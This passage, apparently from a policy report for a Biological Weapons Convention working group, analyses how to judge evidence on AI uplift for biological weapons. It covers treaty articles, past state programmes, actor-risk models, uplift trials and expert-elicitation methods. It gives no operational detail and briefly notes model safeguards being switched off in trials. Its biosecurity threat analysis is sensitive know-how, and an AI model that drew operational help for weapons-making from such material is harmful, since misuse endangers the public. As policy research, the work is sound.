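Disclosure would work reasonably well for some members. A microbiologist who has advised an AI developer would declare that work, and colleagues would read her comments on the developer's trial with that in mind. Deciding what she may do after that is harder. If she has to withdraw from the whole discussion, the committee may lose one of its few members who understand these trials, since many specialists in this small field have worked with developers or received money from them. If she may draft the finding, the disclosure will have achieved little.

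IARC can bring in people who have valuable knowledge but also a conflict of interest as "invited specialists". They answer questions but do not draft the text on the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The BWC draft already lets the chair of a temporary working group invite outside experts to contribute, so the states could add a similar restriction without redesigning the process.

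The August 2026 session left open what should happen to an expert who does not declare a conflict of interest. According to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some feared that the rule would be ineffective without sanctions, and someone asked whether the state that nominated the expert should be at fault. In an editorial note, Guthrie wrote that, in his experience of advisory committees, experts take the process seriously because an incomplete declaration can damage their reputation and endanger future roles and funding.

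His argument is fair for academics, whose careers depend on being trusted by many institutions. It is weaker for someone whose employer, such as a company or a defence ministry, is content with the omission. Blaming the nominating state instead would turn one person's failure into a dispute between governments, in a forum where the accused government could block consensus. It would also discourage states from nominating people with industry experience. Removing the expert would be more proportionate, and the delegates have already settled how to replace a committee member who leaves early.

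A sanction also requires someone to discover the omission. In AI, many of the relevant ties are consulting contracts, confidential testing agreements and shares in private companies, which outsiders rarely see. If the committee published its members' declarations alongside each report, journalists and rival researchers could compare them with what they know. Publication would need less negotiation than a system of penalties, and it could expose omissions to the reputational pressure that Guthrie described.

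## Novices, trained groups and state programmes

Even if a committee trusts a study, it still has to ask whose abilities the study measured. Most uplift trials recruit novices, but the BWC binds governments, so a delegation could reasonably ask why a treaty body should spend its few meeting days on these trials. The answer depends on which treaty article the states want advice about.

### Articles I, III and IV

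Article I covers what governments do themselves. Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of using them as weapons. In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference agreed that this covers agents of any origin and method of production. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints that declaration. A state that used AI to design a weapon would therefore already be breaking the treaty. Uplift studies are relevant to Article I only if they help show whether AI makes a government programme faster, more capable or easier to hide.

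Article III bars a party from transferring the prohibited items to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes individuals. It also bars a party from assisting, encouraging or inducing others to make them, but only if those others are states, groups of states or international organisations. This difference matters for AI because a chatbot provides advice, not agents or equipment. Read strictly, the article would cover a government that gave another government's weapons programme access to a specialised model, but perhaps not a government that carelessly let a lone extremist use it.

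The UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*, omits the difference and paraphrases the promise as one not to assist "anyone". The states came close to the same reading in 2006, when they agreed that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and sub-national levels. A body of scientists should not try to settle this legal question, and it has little need to because Article IV covers individuals much more plainly.

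Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. In 2006 the parties called for criminal laws, and for security in laboratories and during transport. A government cannot judge which measures are necessary without some idea of what an untrained person could do, so novice studies are more clearly relevant to this article than to any other part of the treaty. The BWC does not bind AI companies, but the countries where they operate can regulate them to meet their own obligations under Article IV.

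According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, United Nations Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) was meant to ensure that states prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring materials that could support the use of biological or chemical weapons. The resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the BWC. It has its own committee in New York, so it would not widen the Geneva mechanism's mandate, but it makes it harder for states to argue that lone actors are not their concern.

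### Do novice trials matter to a treaty between states?

The argument that novice studies matter little rests on the fact that government weapons programmes employ trained scientists. If AI helps a film student grow cells, that reveals almost nothing about how much it would help a ministry with 100 microbiologists who can already grow them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* makes the related point that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it and harmless if a potential terrorist does. It adds that a few highly sophisticated bad actors would probably already know, or soon rediscover, anything easy to find. A finding of high or low uplift among novices therefore cannot be applied to states.

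Diplomats are also comfortable discussing novices, because doing so does not require accusing any government. A mechanism that reported only on lone actors could leave the treaty's central prohibition unexamined for years.

These objections are right about Article I but do not account for the rest of the treaty. Article IV, on prevention, is just as binding, and if an amateur built a biological weapon, the government of the country where it was built would have failed to prevent it. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a November commentary for UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argued that measures to strengthen the convention must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled ones.

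Novice trials can also help governments choose measures. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory, equipment and materials, so its results describe what might happen after someone has got past controls such as laboratory security and checks on purchases. If better AI advice made the bench work easier, governments would have to rely more on those controls.

Some delegations may suspect that a finding under Article III or IV is a pretext for export controls. The states parties agreed in 2006 that they should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, and transfer controls remain among the most contested subjects in the negotiations. A working group could reduce this suspicion by reporting what novices can do and leaving the choice of controls to governments.

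### What past programmes achieved

Nobody can run a trial on a state programme, so the historical record is the main evidence about what limits one. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that hold the BWC's official copies, secretly expanded its programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. The programme could produce weapons on an industrial scale, but its work on new, engineered agents progressed much less than its size and budget would suggest.

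Iraq's programme was much smaller. The government began it in the 1970s, abandoned it, and revived it in the mid-1980s. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, though UN inspectors later judged the weapons crude. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not yet a full party when it built the weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was wealthy and had some members with scientific training, including a former graduate student in virology who led its biological work. Its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. When it released biological material from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. It then relied on chemical weapons, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Japan had joined the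 BWC in 1982 and had a law against biological weapons, but these did not prevent the attempts.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University, studied the Soviet and Iraqi programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argued that the way programmes organised people was more often the main obstacle than a lack of materials or published knowledge. Soviet secrecy kept institutes from learning from one another. When the authorities moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, they sent experienced staff as well as written instructions, but the plant still needed years to make the process work. Iraq had few people with relevant experience, and its leaders wanted quick results.

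Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, reached a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She criticised American intelligence analysts for treating equipment and published techniques as if they were a working capability. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which turned out not to exist. Research outside weapons programmes supports her emphasis on skill. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews in which the group that synthesised poliovirus said that repeating the experiment was very challenging and slow, even for virologists who knew the system.

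These histories are good evidence that money and documents were not enough, but weaker evidence about the future, because there are few cases, most of the records are secret, and much of the testimony was given by participants years later. Some skills that only specialists had in 1985 may also now be available from a video or a chatbot, as Brent and McKelvey would argue.

### What AI could change for a state

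AI could most obviously reduce the number of skilled staff a programme needs. A government that could not recruit a particular specialist might get part of that person's knowledge from a model. Anthropic's redefined threshold for novel weapons is roughly about this possibility. AI might also help with the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described, since a model with access to every institute's records could pass on lessons that the institutes did not share with one another. But the security service would have to allow this, and a leadership that forbids colleagues to talk to one another might not. A model also would not help much if frightened scientists had recorded false successes.

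How much time AI saves depends on how a programme spends its time. If reading, planning and analysing results take 30 per cent of the time and AI makes this work ten times as fast, the whole project would still take 73 per cent as long as before, because the other 70 per cent is spent on building, growing, testing and waiting. Even if the desk work took no time, AI would save only 30 per cent. AI could save more by preventing failed experiments, but nobody has published a measurement of that effect in a comparable programme.

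States may have the most to gain from AI in developing novel agents. Sandbrink (2023) expected language models to lower barriers to misuse. By contrast, he argued that biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data that can propose new molecules, would extend what sophisticated actors can do and might make possible pandemic pathogens much worse than any seen so far. Trials in which novices consult chatbots do not test his claim about design tools.

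AI might also make a programme easier to conceal. The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid large programmes for years without AI, but a programme with fewer people and fewer failed experiments would leave fewer traces. A government could avoid leaving records with a commercial provider by running an openly available model on its own computers. Without formal verification, other states depend heavily on their own intelligence services and on defectors to detect such programmes.

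For a group like Aum Shinrikyo, AI might make weapons other than biological ones more attractive. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI's help with planning also makes it easier to use bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so it does not yet change the calculation much for someone who wants to cause harm. It adds that robotics and automated laboratories could change this by reducing the skill needed.

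### The Sandberg and Nelson model

If AI helps everyone a little, the overall danger depends on who is most likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the biological risk from many weak actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. In its model, an actor must complete a chain of N independent steps, from forming the intention to causing a biological event.

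The model makes two main assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory. The second is that actors' power follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by the same factor. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes this pattern in deaths from biological and chemical terrorism, where past studies suggest that an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely.

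One simple way to write such a model is:

expected successes = n(x) × [x / (x + d)]^N

Here x is an actor's power, n(x) is the number of actors with that power who try, d is the difficulty of each step, and N is the number of steps. An actor whose power equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each step.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 individuals with a power of 1, 100 groups with a power of 10 and ten states with a power of 100 all make an attempt, and that each step has a difficulty of 10. An individual then has a 9 per cent chance of completing a single step, a group 50 per cent and a state 91 per cent.

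| Steps in the chain | Expected successes: individuals | Groups | States | Most likely source of a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.00005 | 0.8 | 5.1 | States (87%) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 7.5 | Groups (60%) |
| 1 | 91 | 50 | 9 | Individuals (61%) |

This pattern matches the conclusions in *Who Should We Fear More*. If a biological event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. In 1984, for example, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, an attack that required few steps. Nobody died, and the group needed far fewer resources than a state has.

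The number of steps is therefore crucial, but it is not obvious when AI has removed one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which is about an AI model for designing proteins, uses a seven-step chain and argues that making several steps easier in effect shortens the chain. The paper acknowledges that judging which steps the model makes easier is subjective.

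The argument is also hard to reconcile with another of Sandberg and Nelson's results, that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Suppose a group has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of six steps and a 1 per cent chance at the seventh, so that its overall chance is about 0.5 per cent. If AI made the six easy steps certain, the overall chance would rise to 1 per cent. If AI instead raised the chance at the hard step to 10 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 5 per cent.

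So it matters a good deal which steps AI helps with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Murray et al., 2026) divides the process into six stages and judges that AI's help in the first is mainly informational, while several later stages are limited mostly by physical work or tacit knowledge. If that is right, planning studies mostly measure uplift at the stage where it matters least.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, took the idea of a hardest step much further. He argued that one late stage of developing a novel agent is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier stages, and that AI does not make it easier because the difficulty lies in collecting real-world data. He concluded that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could produce an agent capable of global catastrophe, and that governments should use intelligence services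 to look for the large footprint such a programme would leave. His multiplier is a judgement rather than a measurement, and his conclusion does not cover known agents or smaller attacks. His advice would be less useful if AI let a state shrink that footprint.

Small gains at every step could still compound. If AI multiplied an individual's chance at each of seven steps by 1.42, the Active Site trial's best estimate for a typical laboratory task, the chance of completing the chain would rise almost twelvefold. But the trial's credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which over seven steps gives anything from an eightfold fall to a rise of about 850 times. Even an 850-fold rise would leave the 1,000 individuals in the table with 0.04 expected successes, against 5.1 for the states. Novices' chances could therefore rise many times over while most of the risk still came from states, provided the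 chain is long and every step is hard for an amateur.

The model is useful for reasoning about such questions but cannot settle them. Its two main assumptions are not measurements, and its results depend on how steeply the number of actors falls as their power rises. It also assumes that actors already intend to attack. Most capable governments do not want biological weapons, so the ten states in the example might really be two, or none. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) concentrates on shaping states' intentions so that they continue not to want such weapons.

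### The missing evidence on trained people

In the model, most of the risk for long chains comes from the actors that researchers have studied least. The evidence on trained people comes almost entirely from the planning studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their participants worked on paper for hours or days, whereas a weapons programme has teams working in laboratories for years.

Nobody had published a laboratory trial of AI uplift in trained biologists by May 2026, and this still appeared to be true that November. In the closest work, which OpenAI described in December 2025, an AI model proposed improvements to an existing laboratory method. This suggests that AI can help professionals, but OpenAI did not compare scientists with and without AI.

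The gap is worrying because a trained person with access to a laboratory has already passed several of the steps that stop novices. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project whose participants identified only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial. Better laboratory security under Article IV is aimed at insiders, for whom AI may matter less than access to a laboratory.

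Trials with trained groups would be expensive. If half of the teams with only the internet succeeded at a task and AI raised the rate to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 teams in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. With three people per team, the trial would need about 540 skilled scientists. It would be cheaper to compare ordinary biotechnology teams doing harmless work with and without AI, and to measure time and failed experiments as well as success.

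No such trial would directly measure uplift to a state weapons programme. A government that ran one on its own scientists would be unlikely to publish it, and if the work had an offensive purpose, it would breach Article I. Developers' evaluations do not supply this evidence either, since their main thresholds mostly concern less capable actors. Murray and colleagues grouped Anthropic's threshold for known weapons with OpenAI's "High" level and a Google DeepMind level that refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

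The body should therefore state which kind of actor each finding about uplift concerns. The table lists the relevant law and available evidence for each kind of actor.

| Actor | Relevant law | Evidence | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice working alone | Article IV and resolution 1540; Article III if a state supplies materials | Randomised trials on computers and in a laboratory, with 2025 models | Laboratory trials with 2026 models |
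| Trained individual, including an insider | Article IV, especially laboratory security, and resolution 1540; Article III if a state supplies materials | Planning trials with PhD-level biologists; the 2001 letters, which predate modern AI | Any laboratory trial |
| Organised non-state group | Article IV and resolution 1540; Article III if a state supplies materials | RAND's planning exercise with 2023 models; the record of Aum Shinrikyo | Trials of teams with current models |
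| State programme | Article I; Article III if another state helps | The Soviet and Iraqi record; specialists' judgements of AI models | Any direct measurement of uplift |

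## Structured expert judgement

Without trials of state programmes or of trained biologists at the bench, a treaty body would have to rely partly on expert judgement to estimate how much AI helps either. If it simply put experts round a table, the discussion would tend to favour whoever spoke first, was most senior or minded disagreement least. Structured expert elicitation tries to limit these effects by using a set procedure to collect and combine experts' numerical judgements. Researchers have already used such procedures on AI and biological risk, and in the two cases where an answer later became available, most of the experts had been wrong.

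### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, an organiser puts the same questions to each expert separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons. The experts answer again, and the process repeats until the answers settle or time runs out. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can change their positions without losing face.

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Delphi method to study synthetic biology, AI and biological weapons. They approached 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 took part, some of whom attend BWC working group meetings. After individual interviews in February 2024, the experts answered two rounds of online surveys and discussed the results in workshops.

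The researchers counted a question with a rating scale as settled if at least 75 per cent of the experts chose the same point, a much weaker standard than consensus in Geneva. They also recorded a "weak tendential consensus" if 75 per cent of the answers fell within three neighbouring points, although most of the scales had only five. If the 12 respondents had answered a five-point question at random, they would have met this weaker standard a little more than half the time, so meeting it is almost no evidence of agreement.

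The panel fully agreed on some points, including that existing regulations will not keep pace with synthetic biology. But the study provides little information about uplift. Sabra and colleagues mostly asked for ratings, not probabilities, and because their focus was biosecurity, they did not recruit AI specialists. They published in April 2026, more than two years after the interviews, which is a long time in this field.

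The IDEA protocol adds a conversation to Delphi. Its designers described it in Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), and the name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify what the question means, then each privately writes down an estimate. For a quantity, this is usually the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies in the range.
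2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone how the answers compare and asks about the differences. Nobody has to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers, often by taking a simple average.

Discussion often shows that two experts were answering different questions. One may have taken "a novice with AI" to mean a student with a free chatbot, while the other may have pictured an engineer with a year of free time.

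*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people, working remotely in eight groups, predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef over two rounds. Researchers could score the predictions once the events had happened. A group's pooled judgement was almost always more accurate than those of its individual members, and the second round improved on the first. The remote format would appeal to a treaty body with ten funded meeting days a year.

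### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert the same weight. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke began to develop in the 1980s, tests the experts first. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes it as an extension of the opinion pool, a weighted average of people's probabilities.

Analysts start by writing seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts do not. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions about past changes in food prices and real questions about future ones. Experts typically answer each question with a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one.

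The analysts then calculate two scores. The calibration score, between 0 and 1, measures how well an expert's stated uncertainty matches reality. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If the true answers fall outside an expert's ranges half the time, instead of the expected 10 per cent, the score will be close to zero. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. It is needed because an expert could avoid being wrong by answering every question about a percentage with "between 0 and 100", which would be no use to the analysts.

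An expert's weight is the product of the two:

weight = calibration score × information score

The combined probability is the weighted average of the individual ones:

P = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose that two experts estimate the chance that AI would let a certain kind of group finish a certain task. Expert A has a calibration score of 0.4 and an information score of 1.2, so her weight is 0.48. She says 5 per cent. Expert B has scores of 0.02 and 2.5, which give him a weight of 0.05, and he says 40 per cent. The combined answer is:

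(0.48 × 5 + 0.05 × 40) / (0.48 + 0.05) ≈ 8.3 per cent

With equal weights, it would be 22.5 per cent. Expert B gives much narrower ranges, but they miss the true value so often that he has little influence. This is typical of the model, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of 100 or more between experts, while information scores usually differ by a factor of two or three.

Analysts can also give no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, expert B gets no weight and the combined estimate is 5 per cent. The same two opinions produce 5, 8.3 or 22.5 per cent depending on the rule, so a body using this method should choose the rule before anyone sees the answers.

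### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Cooke's weights probably do improve on equal weights, but by less than the best-known comparison suggests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a review of 45 studies in which Cooke and his colleague Goossens compared his weights with equal weights and with relying on the single best expert. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 cases, and were the best of the three in 27. However, the researchers measured success as calibration times information, the same formula that sets the weights. They also scored the combined answers on the seed questions they had used to choose the weights, so the comparison was not an independent test.

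A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 later studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, while equal weighting was better calibrated. Cooke was testing his own method, though the data are available for others to check. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

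*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights with several language models as the experts. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were good, but it became fragile when unreliable ones were added, and Cooke's weights then had a clearer advantage. People may behave differently, but the result makes sense because there is little to gain from weighting experts who are about equally good.

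The gain may therefore be small for a committee of carefully chosen specialists, but it could be larger for a Review Group of up to 189 people whose knowledge of the subject varied widely.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

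The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the specialists put the risk at 1.25 per cent. They estimated that this would fall to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

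The specialists' median risk estimate was slightly lower for an AI that lets half of all untrained people make a virus than for one that does well on a written test, though the first is surely more dangerous. The gap is small and the medians are uncertain, so this may just be noise. It does suggest that the specialists could judge the risk to be "several times higher" but could not be much more precise. The 0.4 per cent estimate is also weaker support for those particular safeguards than it appears, because nobody tested whether they would work as described.

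Most survey participants thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. In April 2025, months after the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8 per cent, about twice the virologists' average. Most participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about something researchers could have measured at the time with the right test and model.

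The panel made this mistake because its members were biologists and biosecurity specialists, and knowing how hard a virology problem is for a person is not enough to judge how hard it is for a language model. The superforecasters, who might have been expected to correct for this, did no better. An advisory body should therefore not ask experts to guess what current AI systems can do if somebody can test those systems.

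Although the condition has been met, later evidence suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5 per cent. In another survey, which the institute ran later in 2025 after the o3 result, the median for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. This may be partly because the two panels differed and AI companies had added safeguards in between. But people are also often poor at predicting how they will react to news, and perhaps many of the specialists in the first survey had imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be more capable in other ways than o3 turned out to be.

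### Breaking the risk into parts

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked people to estimate each part of the problem separately. His model covers attacks by one to five people that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six quantities, including how many people could carry out such an attack, how many of them would try, and how likely an attempt is to start an epidemic.

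Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave a range for each quantity. After seeing what their numbers implied, they made a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. They then read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on the review. The median reviewer put the annual risk at 0.1 per cent, rising to 0.6 per cent if AI greatly helped science graduates with both laboratory work and planning. Righetti's estimates were 0.15 and 1.0 per cent.

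That agreement is weak confirmation, because the reviewers had seen his numbers first. Righetti acknowledged that this gave people more information but also anchored them to it. The reviewers also disagreed deeply, which the medians don't show. In several cases, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's, so each thought the other's view very unlikely to be right. Uncertainty also grew at every stage, with the reviewers' typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

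The approach is still useful, because a disagreement about one quantity is easier to investigate than a disagreement about the whole risk. If two members of a working group differ mainly about how many people would try to make a biological weapon, uplift trials will not narrow their disagreement, and the group can stop arguing about the trials.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial was the second case in which experts' forecasts could be checked against a result. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete the core sequence. The table gives group medians, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

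| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated how often the novices would succeed, and greatly overestimated how much AI would help them. Given the size of the trial, the true success rates could plausibly have been as high as about 15 per cent without AI and 13 per cent with it. The typical forecast of 12 per cent without AI was therefore within the plausible range, but the typical forecast of 27 per cent with AI was well above it.

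Superforecasters came closest on both rates. Parry and colleagues thought forecasting skill might matter more here than subject knowledge, but warned against drawing firm conclusions. They were right to be cautious, because none of the differences they tested between the groups was statistically significant. They called the ranking of the groups robust because it held in more than 75 per cent of simulated samples, but it may have failed to hold in nearly a quarter of them.

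Which group did best also depends on the question. The virologists were furthest out on the success rates, but their forecast ratio of 1.3 is the lowest in the table and close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core sequence when they pooled all the tasks. An advisory body interested in uplift might care more about the ratio than the rates. It would be unwise to read much into one ratio of two medians from 17 people, or to conclude that virologists know less about uplift than superforecasters.

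Parry and colleagues also asked how the results changed respondents' estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When respondents imagined a repeat in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, the median rose to only 0.7 per cent. The small rise seems reasonable, since the question also covered accidental releases and attacks by people who were not novices.

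The range of opinion narrowed in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues took as a sign of growing agreement. But the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, half of them predicted a success rate with AI of between 6 and 7.5 per cent, a narrow range given that they had just overestimated the same figure about fivefold.

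Experts were thus too slow to expect AI to do well on a test and too quick to expect it to help people in a laboratory. A treaty body could not fix this by applying a standard correction to expert judgements, because the two errors shift risk estimates in opposite directions.

### Using the method in Geneva

Public bodies use these procedures. *Review of SEE guidelines* lists guidance from the European Food Safety Authority and the US Environmental Protection Agency. A BWC working group would face several difficulties that these agencies mostly do not.

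Cooke's model needs seed questions, and there are few good ones about uplift. A finished trial whose results are still unpublished can supply some. Parry and colleagues scored their respondents on 12 questions with known answers, mostly to see whether accurate forecasters held different views about the risk. Of the 15 respondents with the best scores, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. A committee that gave weight only to those 15 would have ignored everyone recruited for their knowledge of viruses because of results from a single trial.

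Twelve questions about one trial are also worth fewer than 12 unrelated questions, because anyone who guessed that the novices would struggle would have done well on many of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem. A common rule of thumb for correlated data shows how large it can be:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

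Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between an expert's errors on them. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is just under two.

The same formula applies to the experts. Anyone who follows this subject has read the same dozen or so studies, and many know the people who ran them. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended Righetti's superforecasters to him because they had given good answers in its 2025 study. Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site trial, and one of his specialists owned Gryphon Scientific, whose staff had written the tasks for OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. None of this is improper in such a small field, but if the errors of 25 committee members had a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates would be about as reliable as that of two independent experts. Adding more members from the same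 circle would hardly help. The committee would gain more from people with different evidence, such as former weapons inspectors or laboratory managers from regions that the published studies do not cover.

Some members may know things that they cannot tell the others. A government microbiologist who has read intelligence reports could give a probability but not the reason for it, and the discussion stage depends on reasons. Her colleagues could not distinguish real knowledge from a bluff, or from a sincere mistake like the American claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories. A good score on public seed questions would not show that her secret information is right. The fairest rule is probably to ask every member for an estimate from public evidence only. This would lose some information and nobody could fully enforce it, but other governments could check the evidence behind the finding. Even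 public evidence needs care, as Sabra and colleagues withheld the results of their workshop on attack scenarios because publishing them could be hazardous.

Because governments nominate the experts, a member could submit an extreme number to please their government. If 24 members put a risk at 1 per cent and one puts it at 90, the average is 4.6 per cent but the median is still 1. The median is therefore safer, although a bloc of 13 of the 25 members could still control it. Keeping answers private helps too, because a government cannot easily check whether its nominee followed instructions, but it also shields a nominee who did from scrutiny.

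Performance weights would deal with extreme answers more directly, since a member who scored badly on the seed questions would have little influence, however extreme their answer. But the weights would also rank experts nominated by governments, and some would get zero weight. A government that learned this about its expert might well try to block the report, and could succeed under the consensus rule. The simplest compromise is to publish an equally weighted estimate, calculate the performance-weighted figure as a check, report both if they differ much, and keep individual scores confidential.

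The choice of members would affect the result even if all of them were honest. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts for catastrophic and extinction risks from biology. The exception was natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the experts' was 0.85 per cent. Nobody yet knows which group was right. A committee of disarmament specialists might therefore report a higher risk than a committee of generalists that had read the same studies.

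Waiting would not show who was right for a long time. If the true annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent. If the risk is 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 86 per cent. A decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, even though the higher one is five times as large.

A working group could learn much faster by asking its members to predict each new uplift trial's results before publication. Writing for METR, Righetti called predictions recorded in advance "a very useful reference point" for the Active Site trial. The exercise could run by email and would gradually supply seed questions about uplift itself. It would work much better for novices than for state programmes, because there are no trials of state programmes to predict. Weighting members' views on those programmes by their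 scores would assume that people who can predict how students do in a laboratory can also judge what a government could do, and nobody has tested that.

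## Whether the studies contradict each other

Two uplift studies contradict each other only if they address the same question and their answers cannot both be right. Most published studies address different questions. Researchers chose different participants and AI models, some switched off the models' safeguards, and few watched anyone do laboratory work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest planning studies. It tested an unnamed pre-release model with 527 people, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which develops AI models. The biology section had about 140 participants, each of whom had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group wrote an attack plan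 using only a search engine, and another wrote one with the model. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

The researchers reported "material uplift" only if AI raised a score by at least 10 per cent of its scale, the gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in revised plans. Radiological plans met this standard and biological plans did not. Because the standard is strict, the biology result does not rule out a modest gain. With 49 people using the model from the start and 90 working without it, the smallest effect they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was 2.8 × √(1/49 + 1/90) ≈ 0.5 standard deviations, and the correction made it larger.

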